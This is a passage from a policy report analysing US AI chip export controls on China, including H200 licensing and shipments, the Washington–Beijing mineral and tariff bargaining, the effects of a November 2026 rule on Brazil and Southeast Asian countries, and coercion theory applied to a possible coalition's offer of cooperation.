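An H200 reaches a Chinese laboratory only if Washington licenses the sale, Nvidia ships the chip and Beijing lets it in. Reports about H200 exports often seem to contradict one another because they count different stages of this process.

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that companies had applied for licences to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and BYD were cleared for all the chips they requested, while Alibaba was cleared for 75,000 of about 950,000.

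More than 30% of the approved chips were for these four companies, which the Pentagon lists as having ties to the Chinese military. McGuire called this "astonishing". It is somewhat less so because only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February 2026 and then withdrawn them, and it listed them again in June.

Few of these chips had shipped by the summer. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had clearance in May but none had received an H200. It adds that Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

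Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, from less than 1% in the previous quarter. At an assumed price of about $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, about a ninth of the number approved. The 25% charge on those sales would be about $600 million if it applied to the full price.

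Beijing did not let most of the chips in. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $25,000 a chip, the Hong Kong stock would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported selling. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of those chips as sold or the 600,000 figure is too high.

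American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as exported even though no mainland laboratory can use it. If the 600,000 figure is right, those chips equal about 13% of IFP's estimate of China's total AI compute.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and did not explain why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes no official reason either, but it cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks China had largely refused the deliveries before Nvidia stopped them.

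### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump and Xi met in May 2026 and again in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. Neither meeting changed the chip controls. As Xi arrived in September, Bessent announced that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to extend the Busan truce briefly, to 10 January 2027. Desrochers, Kine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi*, saw few signs of a breakthrough on critical minerals, farm trade or technology. They quote Brett Fetterly, a Republican foreign-policy adviser, who said that two state visits "haven't delivered much on the commercial or economic front".

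The two governments did agree in September to hold talks about AI. Neither presented them as payment for chips.

The extension benefited both sides by keeping rare earths moving to American factories past the November elections and keeping tariffs on Chinese goods from rising. But Washington complains that Beijing has not eased rare earth supplies to American companies as it promised, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Sky News Arabia.

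### Three weeks in November and December

On 15 November 2026 BIS announced its rule on rented chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures.

There is little sign that Trump used the rule as a bargaining move, though it could have been timed to give him something to offer. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Nobody has named a concession that would persuade Washington to withdraw the rule. The summit did not even set a starting date for an earlier plan under which each side would cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods.

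Domestic politics explains the rule's timing at least as well. Huang had resigned days earlier over allegations of affairs with two employees and with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspect of spying for China. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to smuggled chips and expected scrutiny by Congress. The Treasury, which negotiates the truce with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, while Bessent publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips out of China.

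In Shenzhen, Trump took a softer line, telling Fox News that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", when newer chips would be available. He called the H200 and other chips already on sale "semi-obsolete". The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so a three-year wait would leave the decision to the next president. The proposed AI Overwatch Act, now in the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months.

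The next day Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no more (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). On 3 December EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that two forthcoming Nvidia chips would outperform Blackwell and that China should not have the technology.

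Together, these statements amount to a policy of selling China chips a generation or two old, refusing to sell it the newest, and closing the rental market that let Chinese companies use the newest anyway. But the Blackwell remark weakened the US bargaining position, because it gave Beijing reason to expect those chips by 2029 without conceding anything.

China answered the rule mildly at first. On 24 November it extended the expiring pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed at the United States and kept its general licensing system. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity. On 30 November it warned American firms that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize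 the assets of companies that comply with American export controls. The same evening Beijing announced that exports of certain robots and their parts would require licences from 29 December.

Beijing has not called the robot licences a response to the chip rule. If they are one, China chose a countermeasure that hurts American factories much less than a renewed mineral ban would.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with trade, AI regulation and Taiwan on the agenda. If they do not extend the truce, China's pauses on its October 2025 rare earth rules, extra 24% tariff on American goods, port fees and sanctions on American companies will end on 10 January, according to the German investor site aktiencheck's *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The pause on China's gallium ban would end 17 days later.

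### Who can hold out longer

Both countries are trying to replace what the other withholds. The United States needs only small quantities of gallium, which refiners can recover as a by-product of making aluminium. In October 2025 it agreed with Australia to back a plant meant to produce 100 tonnes a year. Magnets will take longer. The Pentagon has bought a large stake in MP Materials, which owns the only big American rare earth mine, and has promised to buy its magnets for ten years, but a new factory under that deal is not due to open until 2028. Separating the heavier rare earths, which keep magnets working when they get hot, will probably take longest, because almost all of that industry is in China.

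American defence contractors will have to stop using Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027, whatever Beijing does. Other American companies may hesitate to switch suppliers because, according to the American warning of 30 November, the new Chinese regulations also create risks for firms that look for other suppliers or inspect their supply chains.

If these dates hold, China's mineral leverage over the United States could weaken substantially around 2028 to 2030. China's HBM shortage should end at about the same time, but the denial of EUV machines will probably last longer, so the coalition has the more durable leverage.

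Withholding chips also creates pressure more slowly than withholding minerals. A car plant can run out of rare-earth magnets within weeks, and its workers and shareholders complain at once. An AI lab short of chips releases its next model some months later than it otherwise would, and its users may not notice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American factories hold two months' stock of magnets, and that a mineral ban then costs the United States 10 a month. The chip ban costs China 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and so on, as its laboratories fall further behind. After t months the losses are

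United States: 10 × (t − 2)

China: t × (t + 1) / 2

for any t of two months or more. After six months the United States has lost 40 and China 21. China's losses overtake America's only in the 17th month, when they reach 153 against 150. The real costs are unknown and neither ban would be complete, but the shape of the problem is realistic. A negotiation that must finish within a few months favours the side with the minerals, and a contest that runs for years favours the side with the chips.

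Trump has negotiated on short deadlines, with truces of 90 days, a year and two months. This helps explain why Chinese mineral controls, in the words of the Straits Times report, "helped pressure Washington to back down" in 2025. Truces give American buyers time to stockpile minerals, which may be why China has kept its licensing system and now extends its pauses by only two months.

Neither the US nor China loses much money by using its export controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. China earns little from selling gallium. These small losses make each side's threat believable, which may be why the truce has lasted more than a year.

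### What Washington got for each release

Since 2025 the United States has lifted or eased four restrictions on chips, chip software or Chinese technology companies. How long each had been in force partly predicts how much it was worth in bargaining.

| What Washington released | In force for | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software, July 2025 | 5 weeks | Faster rare earth licences |
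| H20, July and August 2025 | 3 months | A promised 15% of revenue, and perhaps faster rare earth licences |
| Affiliates rule, November 2025 | 6 weeks | Suspension of China's October rare earth rules, as part of a wider truce |
| H200-class chips, December 2025 | 3 years | A 25% charge, and no announced Chinese concession |

China made concessions in response to new restrictions, but the oldest restrictions brought only money. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and tariffs changed at the same time in three of them. Still, the pattern is what Drezner's work on sanctions would predict. Beijing had already adjusted to the 2022 controls. It had a plan for domestic chips, and Chinese companies were used to working around shortages. The software ban, by contrast, threatened designs that engineers were about to finish.

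The gains also look smaller compared with the two countries' starting positions. In April 2025 American factories could buy Chinese rare earths without special licences. By the end of the year Washington had given up several restrictions and still had less secure access to rare earths than before the tariffs. Leverage from chips helped repair damage from a trade war, which is useful, but Amodei's strategy depends on using it to move Beijing beyond the position it would have held anyway.

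China's refusal of the H200 is good evidence that Beijing would not have conceded much for permission to buy chips two generations old. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of them in warehouses while Chinese companies complained of shortages. The refusal is much weaker evidence about the bargaining value of Blackwell chips, HBM or EUV machines, which China has tried hard to obtain by other means and which Washington has never offered. Beijing may also have held the H200s at the border partly in the hope of a better offer, and Trump's remark about Blackwell would encourage it to wait.

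The main gap in the evidence is that Washington has apparently never offered Beijing chips, machines or licences in return for limits on military AI, tests of dangerous models or anything else the coalition's supporters want from China. No official has made such an offer publicly. The failure to obtain these commitments is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would grant them. It better reflects American priorities, since successive negotiators have given priority to tariffs, soybeans, magnets and revenue.

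Policy has also changed too often for Beijing to know what it would get in return for concessions. In the 20 months from April 2025, Washington banned the H20 and then released it, and tightened the rental rules just before a summit. It also cleared the H200, which Nvidia later stopped shipping. If WilmerHale is right that the government is split, that would explain much of this without any bargaining strategy.

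China's restraint on minerals in November is the best sign that the threat of chip controls might still deter it. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the investment bank Natixis told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so. In her view, Beijing kept exporting minerals because it feared worse restrictions on chips. But Beijing could instead have wanted to keep tariffs down, or to save the mineral ban for January, when a Congress more hostile to chip sales takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls then. If Beijing withholds minerals after a harsher chip law passes, the case for deterrence will be considerably stronger.

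## What the controls tell countries that are neither allies nor targets

Most governments have no part in the bargaining between Washington and Beijing, but American licence rules affect them too. The November 2026 rule put Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand under a licence requirement because, according to Legal 500, the US Bureau of Industry and Security saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. None of them is an adversary of the United States. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Brazil has been designated a "major non-NATO ally" since 2019.

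A government on that list can take the rule as a warning that business with Chinese AI companies now has consequences. It can also see where it ranks, since ordinary buyers in India still need no licence and the United Arab Emirates keeps its favourable terms. It now knows, too, that its supply of chips can stop within days. It might respond by checking data-centre customers more carefully, lobbying for a better rank or looking for a second supplier. Several of these governments are doing all three.

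### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration ranked the whole world in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published a week before leaving office in January 2025. The 18 partners could import chips almost freely, and the arms-embargoed countries and Macau could not import them. The remaining countries, roughly 120, formed a middle tier, and BIS capped the computing power that each could buy from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million of total processing performance (TPP). With an H100 at about 15,800, that is

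790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

for a whole country over three years, about as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly owned. The rule offered several ways to buy outside the cap or raise it.

| Route for a middle-tier country | Approximate limit, in H100s | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year for each buyer | None beyond basic paperwork; did not count towards the cap |
| Agreement between governments | Cap doubles to 100,000 | Align export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with Washington |
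| Approved local company | 320,000 for each company in each country | Meet American security standards |
| Approved company from the US or a partner | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Same standards, and at least 75% of its computing power in the US or partner countries |

The security standards required an approved company to protect its data centres at the level the US government requires for its own sensitive unclassified data, guard the buildings, vet staff, report regularly and limit its dependence on suppliers from embargoed countries. A large American cloud provider could meet most of these requirements with systems it already had, while a new company in Warsaw or Bangalore would have had to build them. The rule therefore made it easier for a middle-tier country to host American data centres than to own large ones.

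It also divided the European Union, placing ten members among the partners and seventeen in the middle tier. The European Commission objected that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland, a NATO member that buys much of its weaponry from the United States, protested through its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski. Switzerland, which runs one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, raised its ranking with American officials. India lobbied the new administration directly, and in February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a plan for American AI infrastructure in India.

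The Gulf states had money to invest and Chinese partners to turn to. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Saudi Arabia, already facing limits on American chips, had expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu. People who favoured wide exports told Carnegie that India and the Emirates might stop cooperating on AI safety if Washington restricted their supply. Their opponents worried, as Amodei does, that data centres could be seized, and also that host governments could steal the models inside.

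On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, complaining that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The foreign protests may have helped, but Nvidia had also fought the rule and the new administration wanted exports. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, 18 months later. The document rescinding it also put five countries from the old middle tier under a licence requirement with no cap and no standard route to approval.

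### Deals in place of tiers

From May 2025 Washington negotiated with countries one at a time. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United States and the Emirates announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and press reports said the plan was to supply up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), each approval was equivalent to about 124,000 H100s, roughly two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country.

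The Emirates got even better terms in July 2026, when BIS changed its country groups. Legal 500 notes that, besides the presumption of approval, shipments there need no licence if the recipient and all the users are on an approved list. Few middle-tier countries could offer enough in return to get such terms. Countries like Kenya or Peru may have been better off with a published cap than having to negotiate.

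Two programmes were meant to reach more countries. Under an executive order of July 2025, American companies can form consortia that sell a complete package of chips, servers, models and security abroad, with help from federal lenders. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, whose member countries pledge to build supply chains for chips and AI together, from minerals to finished models. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. India, Qatar and the Emirates followed in early 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Pax Silica expanded in June 2026 and that 35 countries signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity.

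Pax Silica looks like the early stage of the coalition Amodei wants, but its benefits are uncertain. Singapore signed at the start but was on the diversion list eleven months later. Other American policies also do not always match what the United States is offering. Four days after BIS announced the November rule, which exempts American-owned data centres abroad from the new country licences, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026).

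On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person used its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The interruption was brief, but it alarmed allies because the chip rules had always treated them as insiders and they had begun to see such models as part of their defence against cyberattacks. After a new export rule, an American company can switch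 off a rented model the same day, although a chip already in a London data centre would keep working.

### Reactions in the five listed countries

None of the five governments retaliated, and the four in Southeast Asia offered to cooperate almost at once. After sitting next to Trump at a summit in Manila on 17 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies and on where chips end up, but would not itself enforce another country's controls, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. A week later he described talks on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", but complained that Washington had withheld some of the information Singapore had requested for its investigation of Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Singapore working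 with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

Malaysia depends more on these data centres. The industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). Even so, its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply". In the worst case considered by the bank CIMB, a six-month disruption with a quarter of construction postponed would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysian growth in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia's economy has been growing by about 5% a year, so the country can afford to comply, though perhaps not every data-centre owner can.

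Malaysia is more willing than able to enforce the controls. It does not require importers of AI chips to hold a licence or data centres to disclose their users. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers and told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Three weeks earlier he had said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Washington blacklisted the Malaysian arm before the end of the month.

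On 13 November the newspaper Thairath reported that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, thought a problem with American policy was unlikely to affect his country. Two weeks later Nvidia had paused all AI server shipments to Thailand and its three neighbours, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The rule promised case-by-case review, but Nvidia stopped shipping while it worked out how to comply. Thailand's vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her government would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming".

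Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, reminded Washington that her country was non-aligned and "a friend of the US" (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). She then announced a common position across ministries, talks with the Americans and a request that data-centre operators find out who their customers are and what they compute (JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026)). The Jakarta Post's editorial was less diplomatic. It expressed fear that Indonesia would become "collateral damage" in a contest it could barely influence, and noted that an investment category made up largely of data centres had brought in $10.7 billion in nine months.

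Brazil's government considered contesting the rule but was not greatly worried, and officials acknowledged that the United States had broad control over the supply, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. Brazilian companies complained more about the exemption for American groups. A Brazilian cloud provider must apply for each purchase and wait, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can equip their Brazilian data centres without a licence. The software industry association ABES said this could make competition unequal, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). ABES has a point, because the exemption would favour American companies even in a country with no smuggling. Analysts at CGS International also expect the large American cloud companies to benefit in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times'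 *‘Chilling effect’*.

BIS has given the five governments some incentive to help. When it reviews a licence for Brazil, it will consider how effective Brazilian export controls are and how far the authorities cooperate (Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026)). But Malaysia was on the list even though it had started cooperating sixteen months earlier. In July 2025, the month in which Bloomberg reported a draft American rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. This made it in effect "an extension of US export controls" (The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*).

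### What China offers instead

China's most useful offer to these countries is free. Its leading developers release open-weight models, which a government can keep using even if relations with Beijing sour. One of the largest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

which is the memory of about 18 H100s. Serving a whole country would take far more chips, but a ministry could run a copy for its own staff on a few dozen. In the five listed countries even that small order needs an American licence, unless the chips are Chinese.

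These models are weaker than the best American ones, but the gap may not matter for most office work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by the British and American governments in which Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That difference would matter to a state that wants the best available cyber defence, but probably not to a school system translating textbooks.

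Adoption figures are rough. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads over the previous year. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads, so they overstate the number of users. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells a competing product, but the pattern is plausible. DeepSeek is strongest where American companies offer no service, which fits the idea that exclusion sends users to Chinese products. Its popularity in Africa has more to do with price, since the chatbot is free and requires no chips in the user's country.

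China has far fewer chips to offer, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Countries that buy from it also risk American displeasure, as BIS warned in May 2025. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Brazil has gone further. Serpro, the state company that runs many federal computer systems, tested Ascend chips in November 2025 and expects a first delivery soon but has no installation date, according to Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*. Serpro says it began diversifying before the American restrictions, will keep buying from Nvidia and plans to test two other makers.

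Beijing also offers these countries a role in making AI rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai, and presented it as giving developing countries an equal say. Regional cooperation is further along. On the day he offered to help with American chip checks, Wong also said that the Southeast Asian countries had agreed to China's proposal to make 2027 a year of joint AI projects.

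### Whether exclusion attracts or repels

Supporters of a coalition expect exclusion to make membership attractive, while critics expect it to push countries towards China or AI systems of their own. Both effects fit in one inequality. A government should join if

p × V − c > W

where V is the value of access to the coalition's chips and models, p is the chance that this access will last, c is the cost of membership, including lost Chinese business, and W is the value of staying outside. Put V at 100, c at 20 and p at 0.9, so that joining is worth 70. A country that can buy chips without joining might value staying outside at 80, and it will not join. If the coalition cuts off non-members and W falls to 40, joining becomes the better choice. But if the coalition keeps changing its rules, so that p falls to 0.5, joining is worth only 30 and the country stays out after all. A better Chinese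 offer would have a similar effect by raising W. The numbers are made up, but they show why a coalition needs to be strict with outsiders and reliable towards members.

The Emirates is the best evidence that exclusion can change a country's behaviour. After Washington extended its licence requirement to the Gulf in 2023, G42 said it would remove Chinese hardware from its systems, and its investment arm sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the large chip deals followed. G42 knew what Washington wanted and received something valuable in return. Malaysia's permits and its retreat from Huawei are further evidence, though Malaysia did not get comparable terms.

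Most evidence of hedging consists of statements and small purchases. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that unpredictable American policy has made middle powers wary of relying on technology they do not control, and cites the growth of national AI programmes. Saif Khan, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, told Axios that after the June directive much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. In October 2026 the Indonesian technology company GoTo launched a language model with 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. When the draft rule leaked in 2025, a Thai technology executive warned in Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports* that a cut-off might force Thailand to turn to Chinese technology, but so far Thailand has asked Washington for chips.

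Almost none of these countries can make a complete break. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They conclude that other states can hope to run and govern models themselves but cannot train the best ones. Governments therefore comply with Washington, keep buying from Nvidia and make low-cost arrangements with China in case American supply is cut off. Axios quotes Emirati official Omran Sharaf describing his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Governments with no assurance of supply have good reason to pursue digital sovereignty, though Jacob Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, dismissed that pursuit as "backward and counterproductive".

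For now this favours the club argument in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, because Washington's terms are hard to refuse when no other supplier can deliver chips in quantity. That could change around the end of the decade if Huawei has enough chips to export and the governments that complied in 2026 have gained little from it. Serpro's order will be an early test, since it would give a large government working experience with Huawei's software.

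### Who writes the rules

A coalition could recruit successfully and still lack the right to make rules for everybody else. Jordan Ryan raised this objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, two days after Amodei's June essay appeared. He accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but argues that it undermines Amodei's remedy. A biological weapon designed with AI, or a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system, would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. Ryan argues that managing such risks requires inspecting the places where they arise, including rivals' laboratories, and giving the states that must obey the rules some part in writing them. He thinks a closed group of friendly democracies cannot easily do either.

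He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although their weak health systems and cyber defences leave them among the most exposed. He prefers the nuclear model, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors covered rivals as well as allies. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying AI, and a body broader than any coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

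Ryan acknowledges that inspection is difficult. Negotiators spent years on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that work on verifying AI should begin early. A defender of the coalition could argue instead that a nearly universal agreement gives little protection without inspection, while a few states that trust each other can start testing models now and admit others later. Nuclear history supports this argument more than Ryan allows. Washington and Moscow wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before other states signed it, and in the 1970s a handful of suppliers met privately to agree on which nuclear goods to withhold. The group they formed later grew to several dozen members.

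The reply works only if the coalition gives outsiders what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states without nuclear weapons. Those states accepted inspection in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. They have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side, but they could cite the treaty to support the complaint. Amodei's proposal offers benefits and says that any country meeting the standards may join. But the November rule was already in force when it gave the five listed countries a say, and only through public comments, open until 19 January 2027.

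## Whether denial spoils a later offer of cooperation

A coalition that has withheld chips for years may eventually want to offer them in return for limits on dangerous AI. China would then have to believe that the pressure will stop once it complies, and it may doubt this after years of pressure. Washington has apparently never made such an offer, so the evidence is indirect and comes from research on coercion, the history of nuclear controls, and the talks about AI that the two governments have held since 2024.

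### A threat needs a promise

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that a threat gives someone a choice only if it comes with an assurance. A guard who says "one more step and I shoot" won't stop anyone who expects to be shot either way. In deterrence the assurance is easy to give, since the guard keeps the promise every day by not shooting. It is harder in compellence, because someone who moves back a mile on demand cannot know whether he will be told to move a second mile, and only a long record of kept promises would remove that doubt.

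Export controls work much like the blockades in the same chapter. A blockade does little harm in its first days, so it rarely provokes a violent response, and it leaves the next decision to the other side. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the United States would issue no more supplies to the French army until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they withdrew.

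Truman made a single demand that anyone could see had been met or not, and he could have resumed supplies at once. The chip controls come with no such demand. BIS justified them by citing China's military modernization and human rights record, but no administration has told Beijing which change would end them. Schelling warns that a demand to "cooperate" is open-ended, unlike "stop where you are." He also knew that a threat can lose its force once the penalty has begun. He once tried to make his children behave by hinting at his anger, until one of them pointed out that he was already angry.

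In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the coercer's promise to hold back if the target complies less believable. Even a severe and credible threat fails if the target expects to be punished whatever it does. His main case is the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme, in which assurances helped to produce the 2015 agreement. In 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In Libya, Muammar Qaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 after repeatedly seeking assurances about his survival in power, and American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

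*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested the theory on a representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute with China. The descriptions varied in how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint after earlier concessions. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its promises. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its promises less so, but a record of restraint restored some faith in the promises. Because the respondents were ordinary citizens imagining a confrontation, the result is only indirect evidence about how Chinese leaders judge Washington. The American record on chips is mixed at best. Washington has kept the suspensions it agreed to at Busan, but China says the November rule on rented chips broke understandings between Trump and Xi.

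### When sincerity does not help

A promise can also fail when both sides are honest and understand each other perfectly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise moderation, but once it is stronger, nobody can hold it to the promise.

In Fearon's model two states divide something worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war with probability w₁ this year and w₂ in every later year. The declining state discounts each future year by a factor δ and would pay a cost c for fighting. It does better to fight now if

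δ × w₂ − w₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 5 and w₁ is 0.5. If the rising state's chance will reach only 0.6, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.05, so peace holds. If it will reach 0.7, the left side is 0.13, so the declining state fights. It fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it doesn't expect an attack.

The coalition is the rising state in Fearon's argument if its lead in AI compounds. It could promise in 2026 to share medicines and scientific advances in 2030, but by then China would have no way to enforce the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the same argument that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops an AI far beyond human ability. Both sides have nuclear weapons, which makes c enormous, so China seems more likely to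 refuse the bargain and spend whatever it can on catching up than to start a war.

The coalition faces the same difficulty. Chips would make China stronger, and China could then drop the limits it had accepted in return for them.

### What denial can buy

A small model shows how trust and time interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that denial costs the target L a year until it becomes self-sufficient in year T. If it makes a deal in year t, it escapes a total loss of L × (T − t), provided the coalition keeps its word, which the target believes will happen with probability p. The largest concession it will make is therefore

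p × L × (T − t)

In any given year, strict denial hurts the target more than loose denial does. But strict denial may also push the target to replace foreign chips sooner and leave it less willing to trust the coalition.

| | Loose denial | Strict denial |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss, L | 6 | 10 |
| Year of self-sufficiency, T | 10 | 7 |
| Trust, p | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Largest concession at the start | 48 | 42 |
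| Largest concession in year 4 | 28.8 | 18 |

With these numbers, strict denial does more damage than loose denial and gives the coalition less bargaining value. That value also shrinks faster, by 6 a year compared with 4.8, so a strict coalition has more reason to bargain early. To match loose denial at the start, it would need p to be about 0.69. By year 4 it would need 0.96, or nearly complete trust.

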